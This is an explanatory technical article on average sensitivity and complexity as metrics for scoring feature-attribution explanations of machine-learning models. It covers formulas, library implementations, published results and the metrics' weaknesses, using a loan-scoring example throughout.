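# Average Sensitivity and Complexity as Measures of Explanation Quality

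## What do these two metrics score, and why use more than one?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers giving how much each input feature contributed to a machine-learning model's output for one input. Average sensitivity and complexity are two metrics for judging such lists. Average sensitivity measures how much the list changes, on average, when the input changes slightly. Complexity measures how many features the list spreads its weight over. Lower is better on both. Neither metric measures whether the numbers are correct, because nobody knows the correct numbers for most trained models.

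Suppose a lender's model scores loan applicants on income, existing debt and length of credit history. One applicant scores one point more than a reference applicant with average values. An attribution method assigns 0.6 of that point to income, 0.3 to debt and 0.1 to credit history. Researchers usually call a vector like (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) an explanation.

The reference applicant is necessary for this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features. They reason that people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For an image model, they suggest a black image as the baseline. Some methods, but not all, satisfy a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the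 model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, as they do for the loan applicant.

### How the main attribution methods work

The methods that need the least computation use slopes. The gradient method takes the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the output changes as that feature changes. Input × Gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. Both use the slope only at the input, which can be very misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0. The output rises by 0.993 between the baseline and the input, but by then the curve has flattened and its slope is only about 0.034. Both methods therefore give the feature a score of only about 0.034, although it accounts for the entire output.

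Integrated Gradients fixes this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, then multiplying by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the curve above, it returns 0.993, the full difference. Expected Gradients repeats this calculation with many baselines drawn from the training data and averages the results.

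Some methods work only on neural networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backward layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. DeepLIFT also works backward, but it divides up the difference between each neuron's activation on the input and its activation on the baseline. Grad-CAM is for convolutional image networks. It weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by their average gradients, producing a coarse heatmap of regions rather than a score for each pixel. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a common variant of LRP gives the same result as Input × Gradient when the network's only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. A benchmark that lists both may therefore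 be counting one method twice.

Other methods need only the model's outputs. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and records how much the output changes. LIME runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, typically linear, that gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model, with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added to the input one at a time. Calculating it exactly for $d$ features takes $2^d$ evaluations, so Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of them.

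SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the results. The same averaging can be applied to almost any other explanation method.

### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Researchers can rarely grade these methods by comparing the output with the true explanation. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023), which evaluates explanations of networks that date climate maps, explains that an exact ground truth requires either perfect knowledge of how the model handles its inputs or a model engineered so that the answer is known in advance. Neither is available for an ordinary trained network. Looking at the explanation doesn't show whether it is correct either. If the lender's explanation attributed most of a decision to the applicant's postcode, the method might be wrong, or the model might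 really be relying on postcodes. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors of the method from errors of the model.

A deeper difficulty is that more than one explanation can be right. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½). With the baseline (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Neither answer is a mistake, but the first spreads importance evenly across both features and the second puts it all on one, so changing only the baseline moves the complexity score from its maximum to its minimum.

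Attribution methods disagree a lot. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Three criteria in place of the truth

Researchers have responded by scoring properties that a good explanation ought to have, whatever the true one is. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) proposed low sensitivity, high faithfulness and low complexity, drawing on philosophy of science. They based low sensitivity on Peter Lipton's idea that an explanation should vary in proportion to changes in the thing it explains, and high faithfulness on David-Hillel Ruben's requirement that an explanation capture what is relevant. They based low complexity on Robert Batterman and Collin Rice's work on minimal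 models, and on the fact that people cannot process much information at once.

If an explanation should vary with the system, as Lipton suggests, it should change when, and only when, the model's behaviour changes. Bhatt and colleagues accordingly say that inputs should have similar explanations if they are close together and have similar outputs.

Low sensitivity and low complexity also have practical value. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, point out that people tend to assume an explanation for one case applies to similar-looking cases, and make bad decisions when it doesn't. An applicant told that income decided the outcome will expect the same to hold if she reapplies with slightly less debt. She also needs a short list of factors with no false leads, because she may act on it. Subhash and colleagues contrast her with a scientist studying a model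 of protein interactions, who can spend longer on a long explanation and would rather weed out false leads than miss a real one. The value of low complexity therefore depends on the reader.

The same three properties are still used together, at least for tabular data. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) chose them for a benchmark on 32 datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They left out localisation, which measures whether an explanation's weight falls inside a region of interest, because a row in a table has no regions. They also left out randomisation tests, which scramble the model to check that the explanation changes, because they considered these better suited to deep networks.

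### What "sensitivity" means elsewhere

The word "sensitivity" causes trouble because it has several unrelated technical meanings, and in some of them more is better.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the word "sensitivity" for two axioms that Integrated Gradients satisfies. Sensitivity(a) requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Sensitivity(b) requires that a feature that doesn't affect the model's output must receive zero. Their example of a violation is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat afterwards. With a baseline of $x = 0$ and an input of $x = 2$, the predictions differ but the gradient at the input is zero, so the gradient method violates Sensitivity(a). But the gradient is also zero everywhere near $x = 2$, so the explanation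 doesn't change there and its average sensitivity is 0, the best possible score.

Ancona and colleagues add a metric called Sensitivity-n, which generalises completeness to subsets of $n$ features by testing whether their attributions add up to the effect of removing them. This metric is much closer to faithfulness than to stability. Bommer and colleagues also sort attribution methods into sensitivity methods, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, which show how strongly the output reacts to each feature, and salience methods, such as Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP, which show how much each feature contributed. A "sensitivity method" may have high or low average sensitivity.

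Subhash and colleagues distinguish the sensitivity of the explanation, which average sensitivity measures, from the sensitivity of the model. The two are connected, because a faithful explanation of a model whose output changes quickly may also have to change quickly.

### Faithfulness correlation

Faithfulness is the criterion that ties an explanation to the model. Bhatt and colleagues measure it with a correlation. Pick a subset of features and add up their attributions. Then set those features to their baseline values, run the model again and note how far the output falls. Repeat this for many subsets of the same size, and compute the Pearson correlation between the sums and the falls:

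$$\mu_F(f, g; x) = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\left(\sum_{i \in S} g(f,x)_i,\;\; f(x) - f\big(x_{[x_S = \bar{x}_S]}\big)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ the attribution method, $g(f,x)_i$ the attribution of feature $i$, and $S$ a subset of fixed size. The last term is the model's output when the features in $S$ take their baseline values $\bar{x}_S$ and the rest keep their original values. The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

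For the loan applicant, suppose each subset contains one feature, and that resetting income lowers the score by 0.5, debt by 0.35, and credit history by 0.15. The correlation between the explanation (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and these drops is 0.98. An explanation with the order reversed, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), would have a correlation of almost exactly −1.

The measure has two weaknesses. With many features there are too many subsets to try, so the score is an estimate from a sample, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. The score also depends on the baseline. In their test on the Adult census dataset, with subsets of two features, a sampling method for Shapley values scored better than the gradient (0.46 to 0.30) when the baseline was all zeros, but worse (0.27 to 0.53) when the baseline was the training average.

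Different measures of faithfulness can disagree. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) replaces the correlation with infidelity, the average squared gap between the change in output that an explanation implies and the change that actually occurs, so lower is better. Multiplying every attribution by ten changes the infidelity but not the correlation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats such disagreement as a practical problem for developers and auditors, since published measures can rank the same two explanations differently.

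Still, some evidence suggests that such scores reflect how useful an explanation is to people. Yeh and colleagues made images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people then used explanations to guess which half the model relied on. They were right 88% of the time with an explanation whose infidelity was 0.00. With three others, whose infidelity ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, they were right 47% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The test favoured the explanation with the lowest infidelity, because the researchers had designed that explanation to minimise infidelity when half the image is removed.

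### Why one score is not enough

Each of the three criteria is easy to satisfy alone. Yeh and colleagues note that an explanation that is the same for every input has the lowest possible sensitivity. Suppose the lender's method returned (1, 0, 0) for every applicant without using the model. The method would be useless, but it would get the best possible score on both metrics. Its average sensitivity would be 0 because the explanation never changes, and its complexity would be 0 because all the weight is on one feature.

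Faithfulness correlation detects it, but only when computed over several applicants. For the applicant above, (1, 0, 0) still gets 0.82, because income did matter most. For another applicant, whose score falls by 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35 when the same three features are reset, the same explanation gets −0.90.

Faithfulness correlation isn't enough on its own either. Adding 1 to every attribution in (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives (1.6, 1.3, 1.1). Every subset of a given size gains the same amount, so the correlation stays at 0.98. But income's share of the total drops from 60% to 40%, which changes the complexity score and would make a reader think the three features mattered about equally.

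Bhatt and colleagues proposed ways to improve explanations by combining several of them, but each procedure targets only one criterion. Two lower complexity, and a third lowers sensitivity by averaging the explanations of neighbouring inputs. They closed by asking whether a single procedure could learn an explanation function that is both less sensitive and less complex.

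## How does average sensitivity measure stability?

Average sensitivity is the average distance between the explanation of one input and the explanations of nearby inputs. A score of 0 means the explanation stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. The score has no upper limit, and its size depends partly on choices unrelated to stability.

### The 2020 definition

For a model $f$, an attribution method $g$ and an input $x$, Bhatt and colleagues define average sensitivity as

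$$\mu_A(f, g, r; x) = \int_{z \in \mathcal{N}_r} D\big(g(f,x),\, g(f,z)\big)\, \mathbb{P}_x(z)\, dz$$

$$\mathcal{N}_r = \{z \in \mathcal{D}_x \mid \rho(x,z) \le r,\; f(x) = f(z)\}$$

The terms are as follows:

- $\mathcal{N}_r$ is the neighbourhood, the set of inputs $z$ that count as close to $x$.
- $\mathcal{D}_x$ is the dataset. Neighbours are real data points, such as other loan applicants.
- $\rho$ is the distance between two inputs. Bhatt and colleagues use the $L_\infty$ distance, which is the largest difference in any single feature.
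- $r$ is the radius, the greatest distance at which an input still counts as a neighbour.
- $f(x) = f(z)$ limits the neighbourhood to inputs with the same output. For a classifier, this means the same predicted class.
- $D$ is the distance between two explanations. Bhatt and colleagues use the $L_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- $\mathbb{P}_x$ is the sampling distribution, which sets how much each neighbour counts. If the weights are equal and add up to 1, the integral is an ordinary mean.

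The lender's model outputs a continuous score, and almost no two applicants will get exactly the same score. The condition is therefore usable there only if it applies to the decision to approve or refuse the loan.

Suppose the lender approves the applicant whose explanation is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for income, debt and credit history, and also approves three similar applicants:

| Neighbour's explanation | Difference from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | $L_2$ distance |
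|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.141 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.141 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (−0.3, 0.3, 0) | 0.424 |

The average sensitivity is the mean of the three distances, 0.236. The max sensitivity is the largest of them, 0.424. Only the third neighbour has a different most important feature. An applicant would probably care about that change most, and the average partly hides it. If the lender had refused the third neighbour, the same-output condition would exclude her from the neighbourhood, and the average would fall to 0.141.

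### How software estimates it

Real data points are realistic neighbours, but a small radius may contain few of them or none. Software therefore usually makes its own neighbours by adding random noise:

1. Compute the explanation of the original input.
2. Add a small random amount to the features.
3. Compute the explanation of the noisy copy.
4. Record the distance between the two explanations.
5. Repeat with fresh noise and average the distances.

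This Monte Carlo estimate approximates an integral with random samples. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so 200 samples give about a third of the error of 20. Each sample needs a new explanation, which takes a lot of computation for methods such as Kernel SHAP that run the model many times. The noise can also produce impossible inputs. Pereira and colleagues encode categories as columns of zeros and ones, and adding noise to such a column would create values like 0.03.

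Quantus, a Python library for scoring explanations, draws 200 samples by default, with uniform noise of up to 0.2. Pereira and colleagues used it with 20 samples and noise bounds of 0.01 and 0.05. The phrase "default settings" is ambiguous because the function's signature has uniform noise and no normalisation, while the parameter descriptions on the same documentation page list Gaussian noise and normalisation.

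Most of this software does not enforce the same-output condition unless the user asks for it. Quantus's page on the Python Package Index describes its robustness metrics as "assuming that model output approximately stayed the same", but the setting that checks for changed predictions is off by default. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, has no such check in its max sensitivity function. MindSpore, a framework from Huawei, passes the model's original outputs and a threshold to the step that makes the noisy copies, which suggests it limits how far the output can move.

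Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions* shows the effect of the check by scoring Integrated Gradients on 32 photographs, with 20 noisy copies of each. It displays the results for 20 of the photographs. With the check on, 8 of those 20 get no score because the model's prediction changed. The 2020 definition would leave out only the neighbours whose prediction changed and keep the photograph.

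Those 8 photographs had unusually stable explanations. Without the check, their average score was 0.0047, compared with 0.0074 for the other 12. Turning the check on therefore raises the average from 0.0064 to 0.0074 and makes the same method look less stable.

### Radius, scale and normalisation

Average sensitivity usually depends heavily on the radius. For example, the model $f(x) = x^2$ has gradient $2x$. If the neighbours lie evenly within a distance $r$ of the input, the gradient changes by $r$ on average. Doubling the radius therefore doubles the score, even though the model and the method stay the same.

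How far noise moves an input also depends on the number of features. Uniform noise of up to 0.2 per feature moves an input with three features by a typical $L_2$ distance of 0.2, but moves a 224 × 224 pixel colour image by about 45, because the small changes add up over 150,528 values.

Bhatt and colleagues also found that sensitivity depends strongly on radius and dimension, but they report that it fell as the radius grew. For a single input, max sensitivity can't fall as the radius grows, because the larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one. The drop may come from averaging over inputs, since a larger radius brings in test points that previously had no neighbours.

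Average sensitivity also depends on the scale of the attributions. If the lender divided its credit scores by 100, every attribution would shrink by the same factor, and the applicant's average sensitivity would drop from 0.236 to 0.00236, even though the explanations would be no more stable. This is a problem when comparing methods whose attributions have different units, such as the gradient, which gives rates of change, and Integrated Gradients, which gives amounts of output.

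Normalisation removes the effect of scale, so the score compares proportions rather than amounts. Suppose a neighbour's explanation is (1.2, 0.6, 0.2), exactly twice the applicant's. The distance between them is 0.678 before normalisation and 0 after dividing each explanation by its total. Whether the doubling should count depends on which comparison the reader cares about. Normalisation also magnifies differences between tiny attributions. The explanations (0.006, 0.003, 0.001) and (0.003, 0.006, 0.001) are 0.004 apart before normalisation and 0.424 apart after it, even though none of the features had much effect on the output.

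Average sensitivity also depends on how the explanations are normalised. The applicant's average sensitivity is 0.236 when each explanation has a total of 1, 0.348 when each has an $L_2$ length of 1, and 0.415 when the largest attribution in each is 1.

Libraries normalise differently. Captum divides the change by the $L_2$ length of the original explanation, which would turn the applicant's max sensitivity of 0.424 into 0.626. attribench's max sensitivity code includes a function that divides each explanation by its largest absolute value. BEExAI divides the change by the size of the noise and multiplies the result by 100. Scores from different libraries are therefore not comparable, even when they have the same name. Quantus' *Getting Started* guide recommends varying the settings to which a metric is most sensitive, which for average sensitivity should include at least the radius and the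 normalisation.

### The 2020 results

Bhatt and colleagues measured six methods on neural networks for three tabular datasets: Adult (census data), Iris (flower measurements), and MIMIC (hospital records). They took a sample of test points, found the training points within the radius of each, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the average sensitivity, with the max sensitivity in brackets.

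| Method | Adult ($r$ = 2) | Iris ($r$ = 0.2) | MIMIC ($r$ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.054 (0.060) | 0.287 (0.310) | 0.005 (0.006) |
| Shapley Sampling | 0.168 (0.191) | 0.345 (0.477) | 0.081 (0.083) |
| Gradient | 0.050 (0.060) | 0.066 (0.068) | 0.028 (0.028) |
| Input × Gradient | 0.071 (0.086) | 0.279 (0.298) | 0.050 (0.077) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.017 (0.019) | 0.462 (0.495) | 0.015 (0.019) |
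| DeepLIFT | 0.074 (0.074) | 0.820 (0.850) | 0.111 (0.135) |

Integrated Gradients is the most stable method on Adult, the gradient is the most stable on Iris, and Kernel SHAP is the most stable on MIMIC. Integrated Gradients ranks second-last on Iris. These results do not support calling any of the six methods the most stable in general.

The average is more than three-quarters of the maximum in 16 of the 18 cells. That would happen if most test points had only a few neighbours, in which case the averages are based on little data.

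A second experiment in the same paper gives very different numbers for SHAP. On Adult, Iris and MIMIC, with explanations rescaled to length 1 and radii of 1, 0.3 and 10, SHAP's average sensitivity is 0.16, 0.22 and 0.47. SHAP is now least stable on MIMIC, where it had been most stable, and its score there is 94 times higher. The change in radius can't easily explain all of this, because on Adult the radius halved and the score tripled. The rescaling probably explains much of the difference.

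### Noise from the explainer itself

In the 2020 table, Shapley Sampling's average sensitivity is 3 times as high as Kernel SHAP's on Adult and 16 times as high on MIMIC, although both methods estimate Shapley values. Random error in the estimates could account for much of the gap.

Methods that use random sampling can give a different explanation each time they run on the same input, so their average sensitivity has a minimum above zero, however similar the inputs are. If each of $d$ attributions has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, two explanations of the same input typically differ by about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$. For three features and a standard deviation of 0.05, that is 0.12, about half of the applicant's score of 0.236.

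In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) studied this noise by running LIME, SHAP and DiCE (which generates counterfactual examples) 50 times on each of 50 unchanged inputs from four datasets. They checked how much the range of scores for one feature overlapped with the range for another. If the ranges for income and debt overlap heavily, you can't reliably tell from a single run which matters more.

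SHAP gave practically identical scores on every run for two of the datasets, but not for the other two. Conti and colleagues also counted how many of the top-ranked features had clearly separate score ranges. For a random forest model, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the dataset, while LIME did at least as well as SHAP on 0% to 36%. This count depends on the gaps between features as well as on the noise, so the ranges of two features with nearly equal importance will overlap even if the method is quite precise.

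Evaluators can measure the explainer's own noise by setting the radius to zero, so that any remaining distance between explanations comes from the explainer. Bhatt and colleagues include a similar test in an appendix, which counts how many attributions differ between two runs on the same input. Using more samples reduces the noise. Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs agree, but only because they repeat the same errors.

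### Max sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate

Yeh and colleagues proposed max sensitivity in 2019:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{MAX}}(g, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \big\|g(f,y) - g(f,x)\big\|$$

Their version allows any input within the radius. Bhatt and colleagues also require the input to be in the dataset and the model to give it the same output as the input being explained.

Max sensitivity is useful when a single misleading explanation could do serious harm, but it is harder to estimate than the average. The largest change found in a sample is at most the true maximum, and it tends to grow with sample size. If the explanation changes sharply in 1% of the neighbourhood, Captum's default of 10 samples has about a 10% chance of finding such a change, while 200 samples have an 87% chance.

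Neither metric takes account of how far away each neighbour is. The local Lipschitz estimate, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2018, does so by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\|g(f,x) - g(f,x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

If the applicant's three neighbours are at distances of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, the ratios are 2.83, 1.41 and 1.41, so the first neighbour now determines the score instead of the third. In the simple case of $f(x) = x^2$ with the gradient method, the estimate no longer depends on the radius and is always 2.

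However, the ratio can grow without limit. The gradient of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero. At an input of 0.001, a neighbour just below zero gives a ratio of nearly 1,000, and inputs closer to zero give higher ratios. Max sensitivity is only 1 at all these points, provided the radius reaches across zero. Yeh and colleagues preferred max sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the attributions do. They also showed that it never exceeds the Lipschitz value multiplied by the radius.

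### When the explanation ought to change

All of these metrics give a worse score to an explanation that changes, even if it changes because the model does. Yeh and colleagues themselves warned that lowering the sensitivity of such an explanation could make it less faithful.

The same-output condition only partly solves the problem. For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient is (1, 0) at (0.51, 0.49), where only the first feature determines the output, and (0, 1) at (0.49, 0.51), where only the second does. The output is 0.51 at both points, but the two explanations are 1.41 apart, and both accurately describe what the model is doing.

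*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar effect in a small neural network. Some noisy copies of an input keep its predicted class, but their internal representations are far from the original's and resemble those of the other class. The network computes the same prediction in a different way, so a good explanation should probably differ too.

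Their solution is a family of relative stability metrics, which divide the relative change in the explanation by a change in the input, the internal representation or the output. The relative change from a vector $a$ to a vector $b$ divides the change in each entry by that entry's original value, then takes the length of the result:

$$\Delta(a, b) = \left\|\frac{a - b}{a}\right\|_p$$

With $e_x$ for the explanation, $\mathcal{L}_x$ for the representation and $h(x)$ for the logits, which are the model's raw output scores, the three metrics are:

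$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta(e_x, e_{x'})}{\max\big(\Delta(x, x'),\, \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

$$\mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta(e_x, e_{x'})}{\max\big(\Delta(\mathcal{L}_x, \mathcal{L}_{x'}),\, \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta(e_x, e_{x'})}{\max\big(\|h(x) - h(x')\|_p,\, \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

RIS, RRS and ROS stand for relative input, representation and output stability. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability. All three use only neighbours with the same predicted class. If the model's representation changes a lot, the denominator of RRS grows, and the explanation can change more without raising the score. ROS uses the absolute change in the logits, so unlike the other two, it depends on the scale of the model's output.

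The numerator divides each feature's change by that feature's own attribution. Agarwal and colleagues chose this so that methods with different scales could be compared, and multiplying every attribution by 100 does leave the score the same. But the division also gives small attributions a large influence on the score. The applicant's first two neighbours are both 0.141 away in $L_2$ distance. In relative terms, with $p = 2$, the first is 0.37 away and the second is 1.05 away, because the second includes a change in credit history, the feature with the smallest attribution.

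Relative stability divides by zero in its numerator if an attribution is exactly zero. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero only in the denominator. A sparse explanation has many attributions at or near zero, so a trivial change can give it a very poor score or no score. The formula itself creates this conflict between stability and sparsity.

ROS also fails on the $\max(x_1, x_2)$ example. The output doesn't change, so the denominator shrinks to $\epsilon_{\min}$ even though a change in the explanation is justified. RRS could do better if the network has separate internal units for the two features, but it requires access to the network's internals.

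Agarwal and colleagues proved that RIS has an upper bound that depends on RRS and on how quickly the network's first layer can change. They tested the bound with 100 inputs per dataset and 50 noisy copies of each input. It always held, but it averaged 233% above the measured value, so it gives little information about how stable a particular explanation is.

### The 2025 challenge to robustness metrics

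Kiourti, Singh and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Robustness* (December 2025) that existing metrics penalize attribution methods for weaknesses in the model. The metrics count inputs as similar if they look alike or have similar numerical values, but the model may treat them very differently. For one example image, the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies when uniform noise was limited to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when the limit was 0.06.

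They propose a metric called Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR). It is the average $L_2$ distance between explanations, as in average sensitivity, but a neighbour $\tilde{x}$ has to satisfy two conditions:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \qquad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Here $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class, $\delta$ limits how much it can change, and $\rho$ now limits the distance between inputs. Kiourti and colleagues find such neighbours by training a separate generative adversarial network (GAN) for each input, using about 1,500 copies of that input. In a GAN, one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training takes 46 seconds for a 32 × 32 image and about 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

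To test the metric, they trained an accurate model and an inaccurate one on each of three image datasets. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the two models were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. Average sensitivity ranked the attribution methods differently for the two models. Integrated Gradients was the least stable method on the accurate CIFAR10 model but the fourth most stable on the inaccurate one. On the chest X-rays, Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, fell from third to last. OSR gave the same ranking for both models on every dataset.

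The results show that average sensitivity depends on the model, but they are weaker evidence that OSR measures the attribution method alone. OSR uses raw distances, so a method could rank last for both models just because it produces large numbers. It is also unclear whether the ranking should stay the same across models, since one method might really be more stable than another on a smooth model and less stable on an erratic one.

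The new condition on outputs is also looser than it looks. Kiourti and colleagues choose a large $\delta$, so in practice the main limit is that the predicted class must not change, which the 2020 definition already requires. As printed, the GAN's extra loss term falls to zero once the logit has dropped by $\delta$ or more, so it pushes the logit away from its original value. In the $\max(x_1, x_2)$ example, the output is identical at both points, so OSR would still give the gradient a bad score for correctly switching features.

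Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, instead tests whether the explanation and the prediction react to the same features. The method hides parts of each image with 5,000 random masks and records how much the prediction and the explanation change each time. It then estimates how strongly each part of the image affects the prediction and the explanation, and computes the rank correlation between the two sets of estimates. An explanation can therefore change a lot and still score well, as long as it changes in response to the features that affect the prediction. But hiding parts of an image is a much larger change than adding slight noise, so a good score doesn't guarantee that two nearly identical inputs will receive similar explanations.

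## How does complexity measure sparsity?

Complexity measures how sparse an explanation is, meaning how much it concentrates its weight on a few features. Unlike average sensitivity, it uses only the explanation itself, so it takes very little computation.

### From attributions to entropy

Bhatt and colleagues' definition has three steps:

1. Take the absolute value of each attribution.
2. Divide each absolute value by the total of all of them. The results are shares that add up to 1.
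3. Compute the Shannon entropy of the shares.

Shannon entropy comes from information theory. If you picked a unit of attribution at random, it would measure how uncertain you were about which feature the unit belonged to. For $d$ features, the formula is

$$p_i = \frac{|g(f,x)_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} |g(f,x)_j|}, \qquad \mu_C(f, g; x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $g(f,x)_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is its share. A feature with no attribution adds nothing to the sum.

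The values in the loan applicant's explanation, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), are already positive and add up to 1, so the first two steps leave them unchanged. Income contributes 0.3065 to the entropy, debt 0.3612 and credit history 0.2303, for a complexity of 0.898 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.) Credit history has 10% of the weight but contributes 26% of the complexity. Minor features generally contribute more to complexity than their share of the weight.

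The lowest score is 0, when one feature has all the weight. The highest is $\ln d$, when all $d$ features have equal shares. Entropy is the average of $\ln(1/p_i)$, weighted by the shares. Because the logarithm curves downwards, this average is at most the logarithm of the weighted average of $1/p_i$. The weighted average of $1/p_i$ equals the number of features with non-zero shares, which is at most $d$, so the score can't exceed $\ln d$. With three features the maximum is 1.099, so the applicant's explanation is closer to an even spread than to a single reason.

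A complexity score in nats is easier to interpret as an effective number of features, which is $e$ raised to the score. If $k$ features share the attribution equally, the effective number is $k$. For the applicant, it is $e^{0.898} = 2.45$ out of 3. If two complexity scores differ by 0.69, the explanation with the higher score has twice the effective number of features, because $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

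Averaging complexity scores before converting them to effective numbers of features gives less weight to the occasional very long explanation than averaging the effective numbers directly. For example, if two explanations have effective numbers of 1 and 9, their complexity scores are 0 and 2.20. The mean score is 1.10, which converts back to 3 features, while the mean of the effective numbers is 5.

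### What the formula ignores

Complexity uses absolute values, so it ignores whether a feature counts for or against the applicant. If debt had counted against her, her explanation might have been (0.6, −0.3, 0.1), and its complexity would still be 0.898. She would probably care about the difference, because the negative value gives her a reason to pay off debt, whereas all three features count in her favour in the original explanation.

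Because complexity divides by the total, it doesn't depend on the scale of the attributions, whereas average sensitivity without normalisation does. Tiny attributions such as (0.006, 0.003, 0.001) therefore also score 0.898. An explanation of all zeros has no score, because the second step would divide by zero. The gradient method produces such explanations wherever the model's output is flat.

Complexity also doesn't depend on which features carry the weight. Swapping the attributions of income and credit history would give the applicant a wrong explanation with the same complexity. Whether she understands the features doesn't affect the score either. An explanation that puts all its weight on one obscure financial ratio has a complexity of 0, while one that divides it equally between income and debt has a complexity of 0.69. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection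 for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, 2026) uses a questionnaire to assess how well people understand a loan model's features, such as credit score. People rate statements such as whether they know what a feature measures and whether they can easily tell if a value is high or low.

Finally, entropy includes features that a reader may never see. Suppose one feature has half the weight and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The complexity is 4.15, or 63 effective features. A bar chart of the top few features would show one long bar and a few almost invisible ones, and most people would call that simple.

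### Why images are a problem

For an image, the features are usually pixels, and entropy does not depend on how they are arranged. An explanation that gives equal weight to only the 2,500 pixels in a 50 × 50 square has a complexity of $\ln 2{,}500 \approx 7.8$. One that gives equal weight to only 50 pixels scattered across the image has a complexity of $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$. By this metric the scattered pixels are much simpler, but a person may find the square easier to read because it is one object in one place. Subhash and colleagues note that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think about complexity, and that some researchers have used visual clarity instead.

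Grouping pixels into larger units can reverse the order. If the features are patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the square covers about 16 to 25 of them and scores 2.4 to 2.7, depending on its position. The scattered pixels still score 3.9 if each falls in a different patch.

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, group features in this way to compare 13 attribution methods on models that process documents. They combine pixels into patches and word fragments into whole words. This makes the explanations easier to read and the comparison fairer. Methods such as feature ablation usually work on groups of features from the start, so without this step their explanations would get lower complexity scores than those of gradient methods, which score each pixel separately.

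The signs of attributions also matter when an evaluator groups them. In one document, Saifullah and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients gave some words a strong positive attribution for their text and a negative one for their position on the page. When they added the two, some of these words ended up with almost no attribution. The effect of such a word on the complexity score therefore depends on whether the evaluator adds the attributions before or after taking absolute values.

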